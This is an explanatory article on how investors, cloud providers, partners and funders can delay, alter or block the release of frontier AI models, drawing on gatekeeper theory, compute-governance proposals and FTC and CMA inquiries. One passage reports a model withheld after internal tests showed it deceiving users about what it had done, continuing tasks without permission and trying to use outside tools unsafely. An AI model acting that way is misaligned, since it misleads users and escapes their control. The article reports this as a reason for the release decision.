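# How investors, cloud providers, partners and funders influence the release of frontier AI models

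## Who can stop a model between training and public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. The developer, meaning the company that trains a model, formally decides when to release it, but few developers train and release models entirely on their own. Investors provide the money. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, run the machines and often sell access to the finished model. Some customers get a model before the public does, and philanthropic donors have paid for part of the work. Any of these groups may examine a model before its release, and some can make it very difficult for the developer to release it.

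A private gatekeeper is a private organization outside the developer whose money, infrastructure or business as a customer lets it delay, change or stop a release. Its examination of a model is called private screening because no public duty requires it to examine the model or report what it finds. The evidence is therefore patchy, which makes it easy to credit a gatekeeper with a decision the developer made alone, or to miss a gatekeeper that acted quietly.

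### From training to general release

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and employees test and use them long before the product is finished. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), this internal period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Safety testing takes up part of that time, but a developer may also keep a model in-house because it speeds up the company's own research and selling access would give competitors the same help.

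Between training and public release, employees have access to the model, and usually only people inside the company can object. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides at that company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

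According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own evaluations in August 2026 could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI says it had also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. For Astra and similar models, it added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model follows its developer's intentions before employees may use it. A model can therefore be delayed several times before any gatekeeper reviews it.

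Outside testers usually come next. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. Testers can object to the developer, but their contracts determine whether they can object in public.

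Selected partners may then get the model before, or instead of, the general public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI announced a "staged release" and "partnership-based model sharing" for GPT-2. In September 2026, organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A partner can report a fault or decline to use the model, but a head start of a few days leaves little time for either to change the wider release.

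Some models go no further than release to selected partners. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. The planned expansion would reach only other customers whom OpenAI had approved for advanced security work. Here the developer screens its partners, rather than a partner screening the model. RUSI objects that in such arrangements each developer draws up its own access tiers ad hoc, and it asks what published criteria developers use and what recourse those left out have.

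Cloud catalogues are another channel through which users reach a model. A catalogue such as Amazon's Bedrock lets business customers use models from several developers through one provider. The provider has to prepare the service beforehand to offer a model on launch day, which gives it a reason to examine the model early. It can refuse to list the model or list it late. A refusal closes that channel but leaves the developer's own service running, unless the provider also supplies the computers that service runs on. The order of stages described here is typical rather than fixed, because a model may well reach a catalogue and the developer's own app on the same day, and a developer can skip the partner stage altogether.

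A developer can still withdraw a model after general release if it keeps the model on servers it controls. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, after a US export-control directive. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can keep a copy. If someone objects after publication, the developer cannot recall those copies.

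### Four kinds of private gatekeeper

An investor owns part of the developer or has agreed to buy part of it. It may hold a board seat or a contractual right of consent. A developer that needs another round of funding has reason to listen even to an investor that has neither.

A cloud provider controls a developer's access to computing power, a place in its catalogue, or both. Computing power gives it much more influence, because a developer can launch a model without being listed in a particular catalogue but needs machines to serve it to millions of people.

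A partner uses the model in its own products, distributes it, or tests it early under an agreement. Its influence comes from the business it gives the developer. It also has knowledge that an investor may lack, because it works with the model directly.

Funders give money without taking ownership. They include foundations and individual donors that support a developer or the organisations that test its models. Funders can attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it, but both give them less influence as the developer finds commercial funding.

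One company can hold several of these roles at once. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells its Claude models through Bedrock and uses them in its own products. A company in Amazon's position earns money from a release as an investor and a reseller, but it may be blamed as a host if the model helps an attacker, and it may also sell a competing model. If it objects to a release, others can't tell from the objection alone which of these interests motivated it.

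### What private screening is not

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. The reported reasons all came from inside the company. According to the Journal's account, relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during testing. The model showed more deception than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed in remarks carried by the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation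 and telling users what work it had done.

Reuters described OpenAI's decision as "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, wrote for the Associated Press of "delaying" it. Both words turned out to fit, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November while GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported, and users of the Astra line waited some weeks longer than planned.

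Based on what OpenAI and the press have made public, OpenAI made this decision itself, so it should not be counted as a case of private screening. Bloomberg also reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock-market listing until the following year. Investors therefore had a lot at stake in its conduct, but that is not evidence that they intervened. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished product without an outside veto, which matters when judging how much difference a gatekeeper makes.

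Decisions to withhold models may become more common. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying Axios, reported in November that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases. If a developer kept its best models in-house, a gatekeeper that could only refuse to distribute models would have no influence over them.

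Paid or invited evaluation also differs from private screening, because the outside tester cannot stop the release. The tester sees the model early and may find something alarming, but the developer grants the access and often pays for the work. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. METR opened its account of GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required such approval.

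The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its 2025 post restrict testers more than the summary suggests. Under them, the outputs of any model not yet released to the public are confidential, as is any work a tester creates by using it. If a tester found a serious fault and OpenAI then shelved the model, the tester would need written permission to publish the finding. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. None of the excerpts includes a right to delay a release.

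Testers can still change what a developer does. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to behave as dangerously as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks. OpenAI kept the power to decide throughout, but it changed its final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

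The terms have since become somewhat looser. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's principles for assessors in September, which include time to fix findings before publication. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation requires it. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief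 executive, pledged in September. That fuller access would let an assessor see and publish more, but would not by itself let the assessor stop a launch.

Government review is separate because a public body conducts it under a public mandate. This is true whether the developer takes part voluntarily, as with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or under a statute such as the EU's AI Act.

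### Formal veto, practical veto and influence

The way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if the developer ignores the objection and releases the model anyway.

A gatekeeper holds a formal veto if the release would breach a contract, a charter or a shareholder agreement. For example, an investor has a veto if the developer has agreed in writing not to release certain models without the investor's consent. This right can be weak in practice, because the investor must learn of the release in time and be willing to enforce the right against a company in which it has a large stake.

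A gatekeeper with a practical veto can withhold something the release needs, such as computing power, distribution or money, even though it has no right to forbid the release. The veto is stronger when the developer has few alternatives or would need a long time to switch to them. A cloud provider that supplies most of a developer's machines could delay a launch until the developer found replacements, but one small provider among many could not. Using the veto also hurts the gatekeeper, since a provider that turns away a popular model loses revenue and may send the developer to a rival.

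A gatekeeper has only influence when the developer can ignore its objection without breaching an obligation or running short of a resource it needs. The gatekeeper may warn the developer, which then decides what to do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this role inside the company, since leadership can reject its recommendations. The gatekeeper may instead warn officials, which can matter more because a government may have powers over the release that the gatekeeper lacks.

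Practical vetoes and influence can work without leaving any record. For example, a developer that expects its cloud provider to object may change the model before asking. A lack of known vetoes is therefore only weak evidence that gatekeepers have no power. It also isn't evidence that they use their power, so a claim of hidden pressure needs support from a document, a witness, or a change in the release that is hard to explain otherwise.

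### Four questions for each case

- When did the gatekeeper get access? A body that sees an early checkpoint can ask for further training. One that sees the launch candidate a few days beforehand can ask for a delay or a tighter filter, and one that first meets the model in public can only press for its withdrawal.

- What could it do? The answer should name the contractual right, the resource it could withhold, or the person it could warn. Access is not enough, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol makes plain: METR had a version without the usual rails and the raw chain of thought, and still had no say over the launch.

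- What did it stand to gain or lose? A warning from a company that profits from the release runs against its own interest, and deserves more weight on that account than one from a competitor. Where a company is both, its warning has to stand on the technical evidence.

- Who outside learned of it, and when? The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch, through a newspaper, and OpenAI confirmed the decision. A private gatekeeper has no duty to do even that much, so its objection may surface years later in a court case, or not at all. Timing matters here as well, since regulators who hear of a problem before a release have choices that they no longer have afterwards.

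## What the theory of gatekeepers predicts

Governments often rely on private companies, called gatekeepers, to stop other people's misconduct. Banks must verify their customers' identities and act against money laundering, and airlines must turn away passengers who break certain rules. For decades, legal scholars have studied when such arrangements work. Most wrote about fraud or online content, but their conclusions depend on what a gatekeeper knows and stands to gain, so they also apply to investors and cloud providers.

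### Kraakman's conditions for relying on gatekeepers

The modern theory starts with the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should penalise people who did not commit misconduct but might have prevented it. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. A whistle-blower, by contrast, tells someone else about the misconduct. In these terms, a cloud provider acts as a gatekeeper when it refuses to host a model and as a whistle-blower when it warns officials about one.

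Kraakman saw this liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly, with its own costs. He thought it was likely to succeed only under four conditions.

One condition in Kraakman's theory is that the misconduct is serious and penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak to deter it. Frontier models seem to meet this condition. A developer cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent to harm beyond that amount, and no penalty can recall weights that the developer has already published. The largest gap between the theory and private screening is that the theory assumes the law has defined the misconduct, as it has for the false accounts that auditors look for. Releasing a powerful model is usually lawful, and reasonable people disagree about which models are too dangerous to release, so an investor or cloud provider that blocks a release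 is also deciding what counts as misconduct.

Private incentives to prevent the misconduct must also be missing or too weak, since otherwise the law would not need to involve gatekeepers. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that contracts often give certifiers between a producer and a purchaser enough reason to screen carefully, although markets can fail. But people harmed by an AI model may not have purchased anything. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack, for example, may have no contract with the model's developer or with the developer's investors or cloud provider. An investor can lose at most the value of its stake, however large the harm. A cloud provider has more reason to prevent attacks, because attackers may target its own customers, but it too would bear only a fraction of the damage.

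Kraakman's next condition is that gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Investors mostly do not meet this condition when capital is plentiful, because a developer can replace one who objects. An existing shareholder with a contractual right of consent is harder to avoid. A cloud provider that supplies most of a developer's computers comes closer to meeting it than one that only lists the model in a catalogue. But a developer such as Google, which runs its own data centres, needs no outside provider.

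The last condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. An investor normally sees accounts and forecasts, so it would have to hire its own testers or trust the developer's results. A provider preparing to sell a model through its catalogue already has engineers working with it, so testing it for dangerous behaviour costs comparatively little more. A provider that only rents out computing power sees how much the developer uses but not what the model can do. In private screening, no legal rule requires any of them to check for dangers. A gatekeeper may prefer not to check, because a company that found a danger and stayed silent is in a worse position in court than one that never knew.

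A cloud provider that both hosts a model and supplies most of the developer's computing power comes closest to Kraakman's idea of a gatekeeper. An investor without consent rights or technical staff fits that idea poorly.

### Why auditors and rating agencies failed

A gatekeeper may be able to stop misconduct and still choose not to. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, gave the best-known account of how this happens after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. *Understanding Enron* describes auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their reputation on information that investors can't easily check. In theory, an auditor with many clients should not risk its reputation for the fees of one.

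Coffee argues that during the 1990s, auditors and other gatekeepers came to expect that going along with managers' misbehaviour would earn them more and that they would pay less in legal liability for it. In 1994, for example, the US Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against those who had only aided a securities fraud, while accounting firms were earning growing consulting fees from the companies they audited. Companies then had to correct their published earnings more often. Coffee's account does not depend on auditors having become worse at spotting false figures.

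Coffee's 2006 book *Gatekeepers* also examines credit-rating agencies, which sell opinions on whether borrowers will repay. According to a CFA Institute book review, the law professor Frank Partnoy argues that ratings contain little information and yet have become more important and valuable. The reviewer complains that Partnoy does not specify how the agencies performed poorly. One example is the financial crisis of 2008, which *Intermediaries Revisited* counts among the agencies' failures. The same work adds that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of self-dealing, laxity and collusion.

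One explanation for Partnoy's puzzle is that regulations required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so borrowers needed a rating whether or not it was accurate. Similarly, if insurers or regulators began to require a cloud provider's approval before an AI model's release, developers would pay for that approval even if the provider had barely examined the model.

Coffee's account also predicts that investors will become more lenient as their stakes grow, and cloud providers as one developer accounts for more of their revenue, because they would have more to lose from blocking a release. Losing one client would hurt an auditor with hundreds of them less than it would hurt a provider that has built data centres for a single AI company.

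Reputation is also a weaker check on private screening than on auditing. An auditor signs a public opinion, so investors know whom to blame if the accounts prove false. A private gatekeeper that approves a dangerous model usually signs no public document. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* discusses a similar problem with the outside experts that companies hire after misconduct. It argues that public enforcers should give a company credit for using these experts only if they face a real threat of liability "or at minimum transparency". Private gatekeepers of AI models often face neither a real threat of liability nor transparency.

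### Compute providers between developers and regulators

One response is to give the gatekeeper a public duty. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that companies supplying computing power for frontier AI should act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. They give these compute providers four capacities:

- **Security.** The provider protects the model's weights, training data and other secrets from theft.
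- **Record keeping.** It records who uses large amounts of computing power and how much, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
- **Verification.** It confirms customers' identities and checks whether their activity matches what they have declared.
- **Enforcement.** It limits or cuts off computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

For example, if developers had to notify the government before training a model above a certain size, the provider could ask for proof of notification before granting access to the machines. If a developer claimed to be training several small models, each below the threshold, the provider could check that claim against actual usage and report a mismatch.

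Much of the necessary information already exists. Billing records show how many AI chips a customer rented and for how long, which limits how much computation the customer could have done. Power consumption and traffic between servers help distinguish training a model from running one for users. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably identify large training runs and estimate their size without reading the customer's code or data.

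Cloud providers could not determine in the same way which data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. That might become possible through "confidential computing", in which special hardware lets a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose. Enforcement was also difficult, because providers could easily close an account but could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that wanted to stop a single dangerous release might therefore have to shut down the developer's other work, which makes the threat hard to carry out.

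Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, such as model catalogues, from their definition of a compute provider, although they say that the same capacities could help to regulate them. The host of a catalogue knows which models it offers, so it can test a model and remove it without removing the others. It knows more about the model than a company that only rents out machines, but has less power to stop the developer from releasing it elsewhere.

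The proposal used US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, as its main example. Under the order, compute providers were to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It gave the government no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might prove dangerous, and domestic developers reported on themselves. The proposal would have gone further by adding powers to halt training or deployment and possibly requiring developers to show government approval before putting a model on the market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so adopting the proposal in the United States would require a different legal basis.

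Heim and colleagues call their proposal a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. They leave the international legal questions largely open, and they warn that customers might move to countries with looser rules. Developers could also try to split a training run among several providers. Given how quickly training runs were growing, Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need more than ten providers to evade a threshold set just above existing models, which would be difficult to organise and hide. A larger uncertainty is whether frontier AI will continue to need large data centres.

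The most serious limit here is collusion. When a compute provider and a developer are the same company or close financial partners, both profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to report falsely. The proposal gives Google, OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon as examples, which cover much of the frontier. The companies best placed to screen a model are therefore often those whose reports regulators should trust least. The proposal suggests more outside scrutiny, protection for whistle-blowers and possibly antitrust limits on the partnerships.

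This proposal differs from private screening in who writes the rules. In most of the proposal, a public authority sets a standard and the provider helps to enforce it. But Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could add safety requirements to their own terms of service and enforce them independently. That would be private screening, and it would depend on the provider's incentives.

### A simple model of the gatekeeper's decision

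A short calculation shows how those incentives can produce mistakes in both directions. Let p be the probability that a released model causes serious harm, and L the loss to society if it does. The gatekeeper bears only a share s of that loss, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or a fall in the value of its investment. If it blocks the release, it may gain an amount G because a rival's product is delayed. If it allows the release, it gains B. A gatekeeper that considers only its own finances blocks the model if

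p·s·L + G > B.

Society should block the model if the expected harm exceeds the social benefit of the release, V:

p·L > V.

The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of any real model's risk. Suppose that L is $100 billion, s is 5%, B is $300 million and V is $600 million.

| | Dangerous model, no rivalry | Safer model, strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | 1% | 0.1% |
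| Gain from a rival's delay, G | $0 | $400 million |
| Expected harm to society, p·L | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Best decision for society (V = $600 million) | Block | Release |
| Gatekeeper's reasons to block, p·s·L + G | $50 million | $405 million |
| Gatekeeper's decision (B = $300 million) | Release | Block |

In the first case, the gatekeeper would lose $50 million on average from the harm but gain $300 million from the release, so it lets through a model that society should block. In the second, the expected harm hardly affects its decision. The gatekeeper gains more from delaying its rival than from the release, so it blocks a model that society should accept.

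The formulas also give the probability of harm above which each side would block a model. For society, it is V divided by L, or 0.6%. For a gatekeeper with no rival to delay, it is B divided by s·L, or 6%, so the gatekeeper wrongly allows every model whose probability of harm is between the two. Raising s to 50% would remove the gap. Gatekeeper liability is meant to raise s, but Coffee's account of the 1990s describes the reverse, with auditors' expected costs falling while their gains rose.

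Rivalry can hide flaws in the gatekeeper's incentives. If G were $270 million, the gatekeeper's threshold would fall to 0.6%, and it would make the right decision for the wrong reason. If G were $30 million higher, it would equal B, and the gatekeeper would block any model that carried any risk. A few correct decisions are therefore poor evidence that the gatekeeper's incentives are sound.

Gatekeepers can also ask for changes instead of blocking a model outright. Suppose that better filters would reduce p from 1% to 0.2% in the first case. Society's expected loss would fall by $800 million, and the gatekeeper's by $40 million. The gatekeeper would insist on the filters if the delay cost it less than $40 million, even though it would never give up the full $300 million. Private screening should therefore produce small changes and short delays more often than outright refusals, so counting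 only refusals would underestimate its effect.

The model assumes that the gatekeeper knows p, but in practice different testers may reach very different estimates. It also leaves out motives other than money, though managers may refuse a profitable release because they think it wrong. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that blocking a release prevents the harm. If another cloud provider offers the same AI model, society still faces the risk, and the first provider gives up the revenue while avoiding only the losses it would have suffered as the host.

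### Releases with several gatekeepers

Whether a refusal matters depends on how many gatekeepers the developer needs. Suppose there are three, each refuses with a probability of 0.3 (an invented figure), and their decisions are independent. If the developer needs only one to agree, the release fails only when all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance of release is therefore 97.3%. If the developer needs all three to agree, the chance of release falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

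Cloud catalogues resemble the first arrangement, in which one gatekeeper's agreement is enough, because one catalogue can replace another. The most permissive gatekeeper then decides whether the model reaches users. A release needs every gatekeeper's agreement when each controls something different. For example, one might supply the computers, another might hold a right of consent as an investor, and a third might own the product in which the model will appear. The decision then belongs to the most cautious gatekeeper, or to the one with the most to gain from delay.

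Gatekeepers are unlikely to judge independently, because they may read the same test results, consult the same outside experts or hear the same warning from officials. If they always reach the same conclusion, three gatekeepers have the same effect as one, and the chance of release is 70% in either arrangement. If their judgements are only partly linked, the chance lies between 70% and the figure for independent judgements. In the middle row below, the three share a single judgement half of the time and decide independently otherwise.

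| How the gatekeepers decide | Any one is enough | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| With a shared judgement half of the time | 83.7% | 52.2% |
| Always with the same judgement | 70% | 70% |

When gatekeepers' decisions are correlated, a refusal is therefore more effective if developers can choose among gatekeepers, and a release is easier if they need everyone's consent. Whether this is good depends on why the gatekeepers agree. If they have all seen sound evidence of a dangerous flaw, a developer should not be able to get around their refusal by finding a fourth reviewer. But if all three rely on the same faulty test, the second and third reviews add nothing. Three investors in the same developer also share a financial reason to approve its model, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among three reviewers with no stake in the developer.

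Gatekeepers can also be less likely to refuse a model that another has refused. If three gatekeepers each refuse 30% of the time but no two ever refuse the same model, a developer that needs only one of them will always succeed, while one that needs all three will succeed only 10% of the time. Something like this could happen if each provider objected only to the models that competed most closely with its own.

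### The arguments for and against private screening

The best argument for private screening is that some gatekeepers know more than a regulator and can act sooner. A large cloud provider employs security engineers who understand how attackers work, and it may see a model before the public does. If its engineers find a serious flaw, the provider can postpone its own listing of the model that day, while a public agency may first need to gather evidence and establish its legal authority. The provider also has money at risk, which gives it a reason to screen carefully that an unpaid adviser may lack.

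The history of the internet somewhat supports this argument. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, argues that American law could restrain the worst online harms with little intervention because companies already carried, hosted or indexed other people's content. *The New Gatekeepers* studies firms that must police the companies they deal with, and also describes them as a promising tool for regulators with few resources. A small agency could not easily match the engineering staff of the largest cloud providers.

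These advantages matter only when the developer would otherwise have released the model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. But a developer under pressure to match a competitor may dismiss its employees' concerns. A cloud provider that profits from several developers' models might be less concerned about when any one of them launches.

The main objection is that the same business relationship that gives a gatekeeper its access also gives it a conflict of interest. It may approve a dangerous model because it expects to profit, or obstruct a safe one because it sells a competitor. Amazon could have both motives when it examines one of Anthropic's models. Having money at risk doesn't solve this problem, because a gatekeeper can stand to gain from either decision. It didn't solve it for the auditors Coffee discusses, who also had a great deal at risk.

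A developer refused by a private gatekeeper may also have no fair way to challenge the decision, because the gatekeeper need not publish its standards, give reasons or offer an appeal. Users who lose access to the model have even less say. According to a legal reference text on FindLaw, the power of self-regulating professional bodies becomes harder to justify when it affects outsiders, or when the same body makes rules, interprets them and imposes the penalties. A cloud provider that writes its own safety terms and then removes a model under them does all three. *The New Gatekeepers* warns of "unaccountable authority" even when firms enforce rules under a regulator's direction, which private screening lacks.

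Making gatekeepers liable could also make them refuse too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, argued that liability leads internet companies to block lawful material and discourages innovation (CDT, 2012). In the model above, a gatekeeper with a large s and a small B would behave this way because it would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because websites receive far more posts than they can examine individually, whereas a cloud provider handles few frontier models and can study each one. But mistakenly refusing a frontier model affects many more people than removing a single post.

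Private screening may also favour established companies. OpenAI or Google can afford repeated tests and lawyers, and a refusal by one partner will not bankrupt them. A new developer that depends on one cloud provider may have to accept whatever changes it demands. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that stricter requirements could keep out smaller firms and concentrate more power in the largest cloud companies. They propose applying the rules only to the few customers that use enormous computing power. That protects most small businesses but not a new competitor at the frontier, which by definition needs that much computing power.

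Gatekeepers' actual decisions could show which of these accounts is closer to the truth. If gatekeepers mainly use their technical skill, their objections should match the faults that independent testers find, even in models they expect to profit from. If commercial interest dominates, they should object more often to rivals' models and overlook similar faults in their own. Independent testers could check this by running the same tests on gatekeepers' own models and on the models they refused.

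An objection is also easier to believe if the gatekeeper raised it within days of finding the problem than if it waited until its own competing product was ready. The outcome of a decision is harder to interpret. If a model causes no harm after one provider refuses it, it may have been safe all along, or the developer may have fixed the fault before releasing it elsewhere. Harm from an approved model is more informative if the gatekeeper's own tests had already shown the danger.

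To test whether incumbents receive better treatment, researchers would need to find large and small developers whose models performed similarly in safety tests, then compare how long each waited and what changes each had to make. For all of these comparisons, they would also need to know how many models a gatekeeper reviewed without objecting. Outsiders who learn only of the objections cannot distinguish a gatekeeper that objected in five of six reviews from one that objected in five of two hundred.

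## What contracts, filings and competition inquiries reveal

Companies usually don't publish the agreements that could give a cloud provider a formal veto, but parts of them have become public. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain obtained information about them during inquiries, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the main points of theirs, and Anthropic had to file several contracts before it sold shares to the public.

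None of the commercial terms described below gives a cloud provider a general right to stop the release of a frontier model. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI comes closest, because it set conditions on publishing model weights and on where OpenAI could sell access to its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may still be able to block a release in practice through the computers they supply.

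### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google's parent company Alphabet with Anthropic. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how each partnership affected decisions about new product releases. Companies can choose which clauses to disclose in a press release, but they could not do so here. However, the public received only a redacted version of the FTC staff report.

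The staff report came out on 17 January 2025. By then, according to the FTC, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and each cloud provider was also developing its own AI models.

FTC staff found that the cloud providers had acquired significant equity in the developers and, in some cases, a right to part of their revenue. Equity and revenue rights give a provider a reason to want releases, because it earns more when the developer sells more, but they don't let it forbid a release.

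The providers also held consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which varied between partnerships. A right to be consulted lets an investor influence a decision but not block it. A control right can be a formal veto, but it commonly covers events like a merger or the creation of new shares, and such a veto gives the investor no say over products. The FTC's headline findings do not include a right to veto model releases. Exclusivity limits where a developer may buy computing power or sell its models, and it can make a supplier impossible to replace.

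The partnerships also required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. In a hypothetical case, a provider invests $4 billion and requires the developer to spend $3 billion of it on the provider's machines. The developer's engineers will adapt their software to those machines, so moving to another provider later will take time and money. FTC staff were concerned that this could lock developers in. This dependence also strengthens any practical veto the provider has.

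In discussing risks to competition, the FTC report notes that the partnerships also gave cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. A provider that knows how a model performs, or when the model will need more machines, can prepare objections before the public hears of the model. It can also use the information to improve a competing product. Having this information does not by itself let the provider delay a release.

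Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, only partly supported the Commission's decision to publish its staff's report. The report describes contracts that the companies have since rewritten or greatly enlarged, so it is better evidence of the kinds of rights cloud providers negotiate than of the rights they hold now.

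### Britain's test of influence

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in Britain, looked at the same three partnerships under merger law. It can investigate only if one business has gained a new level of control over another. The law firm Macfarlanes describes three levels. A company with "material influence" can affect the other's commercial policy, one with de facto control determines that policy in practice, and one with legal control normally owns a majority of the votes. Moving up a level also counts.

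The CMA first asked for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. According to the law firm Weil, this followed Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement. Microsoft had no seat on the OpenAI board that dismissed him, but it had offered to hire him and any employees who followed. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on the board without any contractual right, which shows why a regulator would want to look beyond formal votes.

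According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page, the regulator formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and reached its decision the next day, so nearly all the work took place in the preliminary stage. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* quotes the regulator's description of a "high level of material influence". Because the level of control had not changed, the partnership fell outside the merger rules.

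A developer's commercial policy includes which products it sells and when, so the CMA's finding supports the view that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's releases. However, the test requires only an ability to influence policy in general, not evidence that Microsoft ever influenced a particular release or that OpenAI could not have refused.

An investor without de facto control could still hold a narrow veto. For example, if Microsoft could forbid OpenAI to publish one kind of model but had no say over OpenAI's prices, hiring or other products, it would not control OpenAI's commercial policy as a whole.

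Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that the decision concerned only jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported. The decision applied to the partnership "in its current form", which took recent changes into account. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity.

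The CMA closed its reviews of Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024. It found that the Amazon partnership did not qualify for investigation because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' share of supply were too small, which reveals little about Amazon's influence. It also found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. But both decisions came before Anthropic's largest agreements with the two companies, so neither can establish how much influence Amazon or Google has today.

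### The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by the time of the CMA's decision, according to Computing. OpenAI restructured later that year, and the two companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft's stake came to roughly 27%, then worth about $135 billion. A stake that large gives Microsoft a strong reason to care about OpenAI's releases, but it is not a majority.

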